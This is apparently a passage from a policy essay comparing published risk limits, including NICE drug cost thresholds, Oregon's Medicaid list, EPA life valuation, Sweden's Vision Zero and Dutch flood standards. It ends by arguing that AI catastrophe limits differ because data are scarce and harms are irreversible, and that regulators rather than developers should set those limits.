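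NICE at first denied having a fixed limit, though its decisions implied one. By 2004 it was describing a range, normally recommending drugs that cost less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year and requiring increasingly strong reasons as the cost rose above £30,000. The range let its committees consider a disease's rarity or weak evidence without appearing to break a rule.

Because the NHS budget is limited, money spent on one patient is unavailable for another, so NICE can justify a refusal as a tragic tradeoff. This is difficult because the patient who loses a cancer drug has a name and a family, while no one can identify the patients who benefit elsewhere.

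Cancer patients and newspapers attacked several refusals, and in 2009 NICE began to accept a cost of about £50,000 for drugs that extended the lives of people close to death. The Conservatives promised more before the 2010 election, and from 2011 their Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, with a budget of £200 million a year. By 2014–15 annual spending had doubled, and the fund had cost about £1.3 billion by the time the government reformed it in 2016. Researchers later examined 47 of the uses it paid for and found evidence of longer survival for only 18, with a typical gain of about three months.

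The episode shows that politicians will sometimes pay to get around a stated limit. But they kept the limit, and the workaround ended largely because of its cost. Since 2016 NICE has decided which drugs enter the fund, and the fund pays for promising ones for a limited time while doctors collect better data.

A stated figure can also be too generous. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the NHS gains one quality-adjusted life year for about £13,000 of spending on existing services. If so, a drug that costs £30,000 per quality-adjusted life year displaces more than twice as much health as it provides. Critics could make this argument only because NICE had published its range.

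In December 2025 the British government announced that it planned to raise the range to £25,000–£35,000 in 2026. NICE expected this to allow three to five more medicines or new uses a year. The government made the change as part of a trade agreement in which the United States promised to spare British medicines from tariffs. It did not base the increase on a new estimate of what the NHS can afford. It also proposed giving ministers the power to set the level, so although the range survived, NICE lost some control over it to people with other goals.

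### Oregon, older Americans and Swedish roads

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for most organ and bone marrow transplants for poor patients so that it could fund other care. A seven-year-old boy with leukaemia died while his family was raising money for a transplant. The state then tried to choose more systematically which care to fund. It planned to cover all residents below the poverty line but to pay only for treatments above a cut-off on a ranked list.

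The first list, in 1990, relied heavily on cost-effectiveness and placed some dental caps above surgery for a life-threatening ectopic pregnancy. The commission in charge withdrew it and based the revised list more on broad categories and its members' judgement, so cost had little influence. In 1992 the federal government rejected the revised plan because the rankings might discriminate against disabled people. It approved another version in 1993, and the programme began in 1994.

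Oregon's open rationing helped it cover many more people, though a growing economy and extra tobacco taxes also contributed. The list saved very little money. Once the state had told people exactly what they would lose, legislators found it hard to move the cut-off. In January 2027, under an agreement with the federal government, Oregon is due to stop using the list to decide coverage.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) attempt to place a lower value on older people's lives ended much sooner. In a 2002 alternative analysis of an air pollution plan, EPA valued the life of someone under 70 at $3.7 million and the life of someone older at $2.3 million. Opponents called the difference the "senior death discount". In May 2003 the agency's head promised that EPA would not use such an adjustment to make decisions.

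One argument for the discount for older people is that they lose fewer years of life. But studies of what people would pay to reduce their own risk gave the discount only weak support, so the protesters also had evidence on their side. EPA kept using a single value for everyone's life. Public objections to valuing lives unequally had been far more effective than objections to putting a monetary value on life at all.

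Sweden took the opposite approach from NICE. In 1997 its parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. The policy's designers held that society may never trade life and health for other benefits. They also moved responsibility from drivers to the people who design roads and vehicles, because drivers will always make mistakes.

Road deaths did fall, but Britain, which openly used a value of life to choose its road safety measures, had similar results:

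| Country | Deaths in 1997 | Deaths in 2007 | Deaths in 2010 | Fall from 1997 to 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 541 | 471 | 266 | 51% |
| Great Britain | 3,599 | 2,946 | 1,850 | 49% |

Sweden had aimed for no more than 270 deaths in 2007 and missed by 200. Deaths then fell steeply, but the fall coincided with a recession, which reduces traffic, and the official count excluded suicides from 2010. Safer cars helped both countries. Some of Sweden's own measures clearly worked, especially cable barriers between opposing lanes, which cut deaths by about three-quarters on the roads where they were installed. Vision Zero may have helped engineers get funding for the barriers, but a country could also justify them by comparing their cost with the lives they save.

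In practice, Sweden kept making the tradeoff that Vision Zero rejects as a moral principle. Its transport agency continued to put a value on a statistical life when it assessed projects, and the country's interim targets specified how many deaths would count as good progress. This inconsistency seems to have done little harm on the roads, where anyone can count the deaths each year and see whether they are falling toward zero.

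### Conditions under which stated limits lasted

| Case | What the authorities stated | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch floods | 1 in 100,000 a year for each person, with stricter standards where worthwhile | In force, with regular reviews |
| British nuclear power | An upper limit, a lower level and a range between them | Extended to other industries |
| American nuclear power | 0.1% of background risk | Still the regulator's goal |
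| American pesticides | Reasonable certainty of no harm, read as about 1 in a million over a lifetime for cancer | Replaced the ban |
| English medicines | A cost range per year of healthy life | Survived, with exceptions and a later rise |
| Oregon's treatments | A ranked list with a cut-off | Lasted three decades with little role for cost |
| Older Americans' lives | A lower value from the age of 70 | Dropped within a year of its use |

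Having a public body in charge helps but isn't enough, because Oregon and EPA were public bodies too. Their most contested figures implied that some people's lives were worth less than others'. The flood and nuclear rules start with a limit that protects everyone, or everyone living near a plant, and let officials weigh costs only after that, which allows people to keep part of the sacred value intact. NICE has no such minimum, which may be one reason politicians have had to make exceptions for dying patients.

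Ranges seem to last longer than single thresholds. British nuclear regulators and NICE can respond to an unusual case without abandoning their rules, whereas the EPA had no discretion under the Delaney clause and lost in court when it tried to create some. But a company can exploit a wide range, and a patient refused treatment under a flexible rule may suspect that a better-connected patient would have received it.

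The rules that have lasted also have a recognised process for changing them. The Dutch review their flood standards every twelve years, and Congress gave EPA a deadline to review old pesticide limits. Without such a process, a change can look like a retreat under pressure, as the increase in NICE's range does.

Public inquiries matter less consistently. Britain's led directly to published limits, and the Dutch and American nuclear authorities consulted for years, but Oregon's first list failed despite dozens of public meetings. Courts and disasters forced several of the decisions. Behrens and Özcan note a similar pattern in American dam safety, where federal guidelines followed a series of failures in the 1970s.

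These cases are well known and were recorded selectively, so they are a poor guide to how often a stated limit survives. They do show that a government can publish a limit without losing public consent. They are weaker evidence that publishing one saves lives, because the Dutch comparison depends on a tenfold increase that nobody carried out, and the improvements in nuclear and food safety have several other explanations.

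### Where AI differs

Van Dantzig had half a century of tide measurements and knew what a flood would destroy. Even so, the official figure for river dikes turned out to be wrong by a factor of about ten. Developers of advanced AI have no similar record of catastrophes, and a new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. A published probability of catastrophe could therefore be wrong by a much larger factor, and decades without one might not reveal the mistake.

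He pointed out a limit to his method, which adds up losses on the assumption that a country can repair the dikes and carry on. He noted that a large enough flood would leave too few resources to recover, that losses would then jump, and that at the extreme "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He could say nothing more about that part of the curve. He also doubted whether averages were a sound basis for a decision when society faces few comparable risks. Human extinction is the clearest example of both problems.

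Behrens and Özcan describe the possible harm from advanced AI as hard to predict, irreversible, large in scale and able to cross borders. The Dutch parliament can set a limit on flood risk because its voters pay for the dikes and live behind them. If one country accepted a 1-in-10,000 chance of a global catastrophe from AI, it would impose that risk on everyone else. A country that set a stricter limit would still be exposed to models built in other countries.

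Safety rules usually follow an accident, but an irreversible AI catastrophe would also leave governments unable to respond with new rules. They could still respond after the 1953 flood and Three Mile Island. A smaller AI accident could prompt rules in the same way, though there is no guarantee that one will come first.

The difference between these fields and AI that would be easiest to change is who sets the limit. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must then show that they meet it. AI developers have mostly chosen their own thresholds and judged their own compliance. This is like asking a polder's property developer to choose the height of the dike, estimate the chance of a flood and decide whether to tell the residents. A regulator would have as little data as the developers, but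 it could set a minimum level of protection for everyone and require evidence before a release, and it would not gain revenue from a lenient limit.
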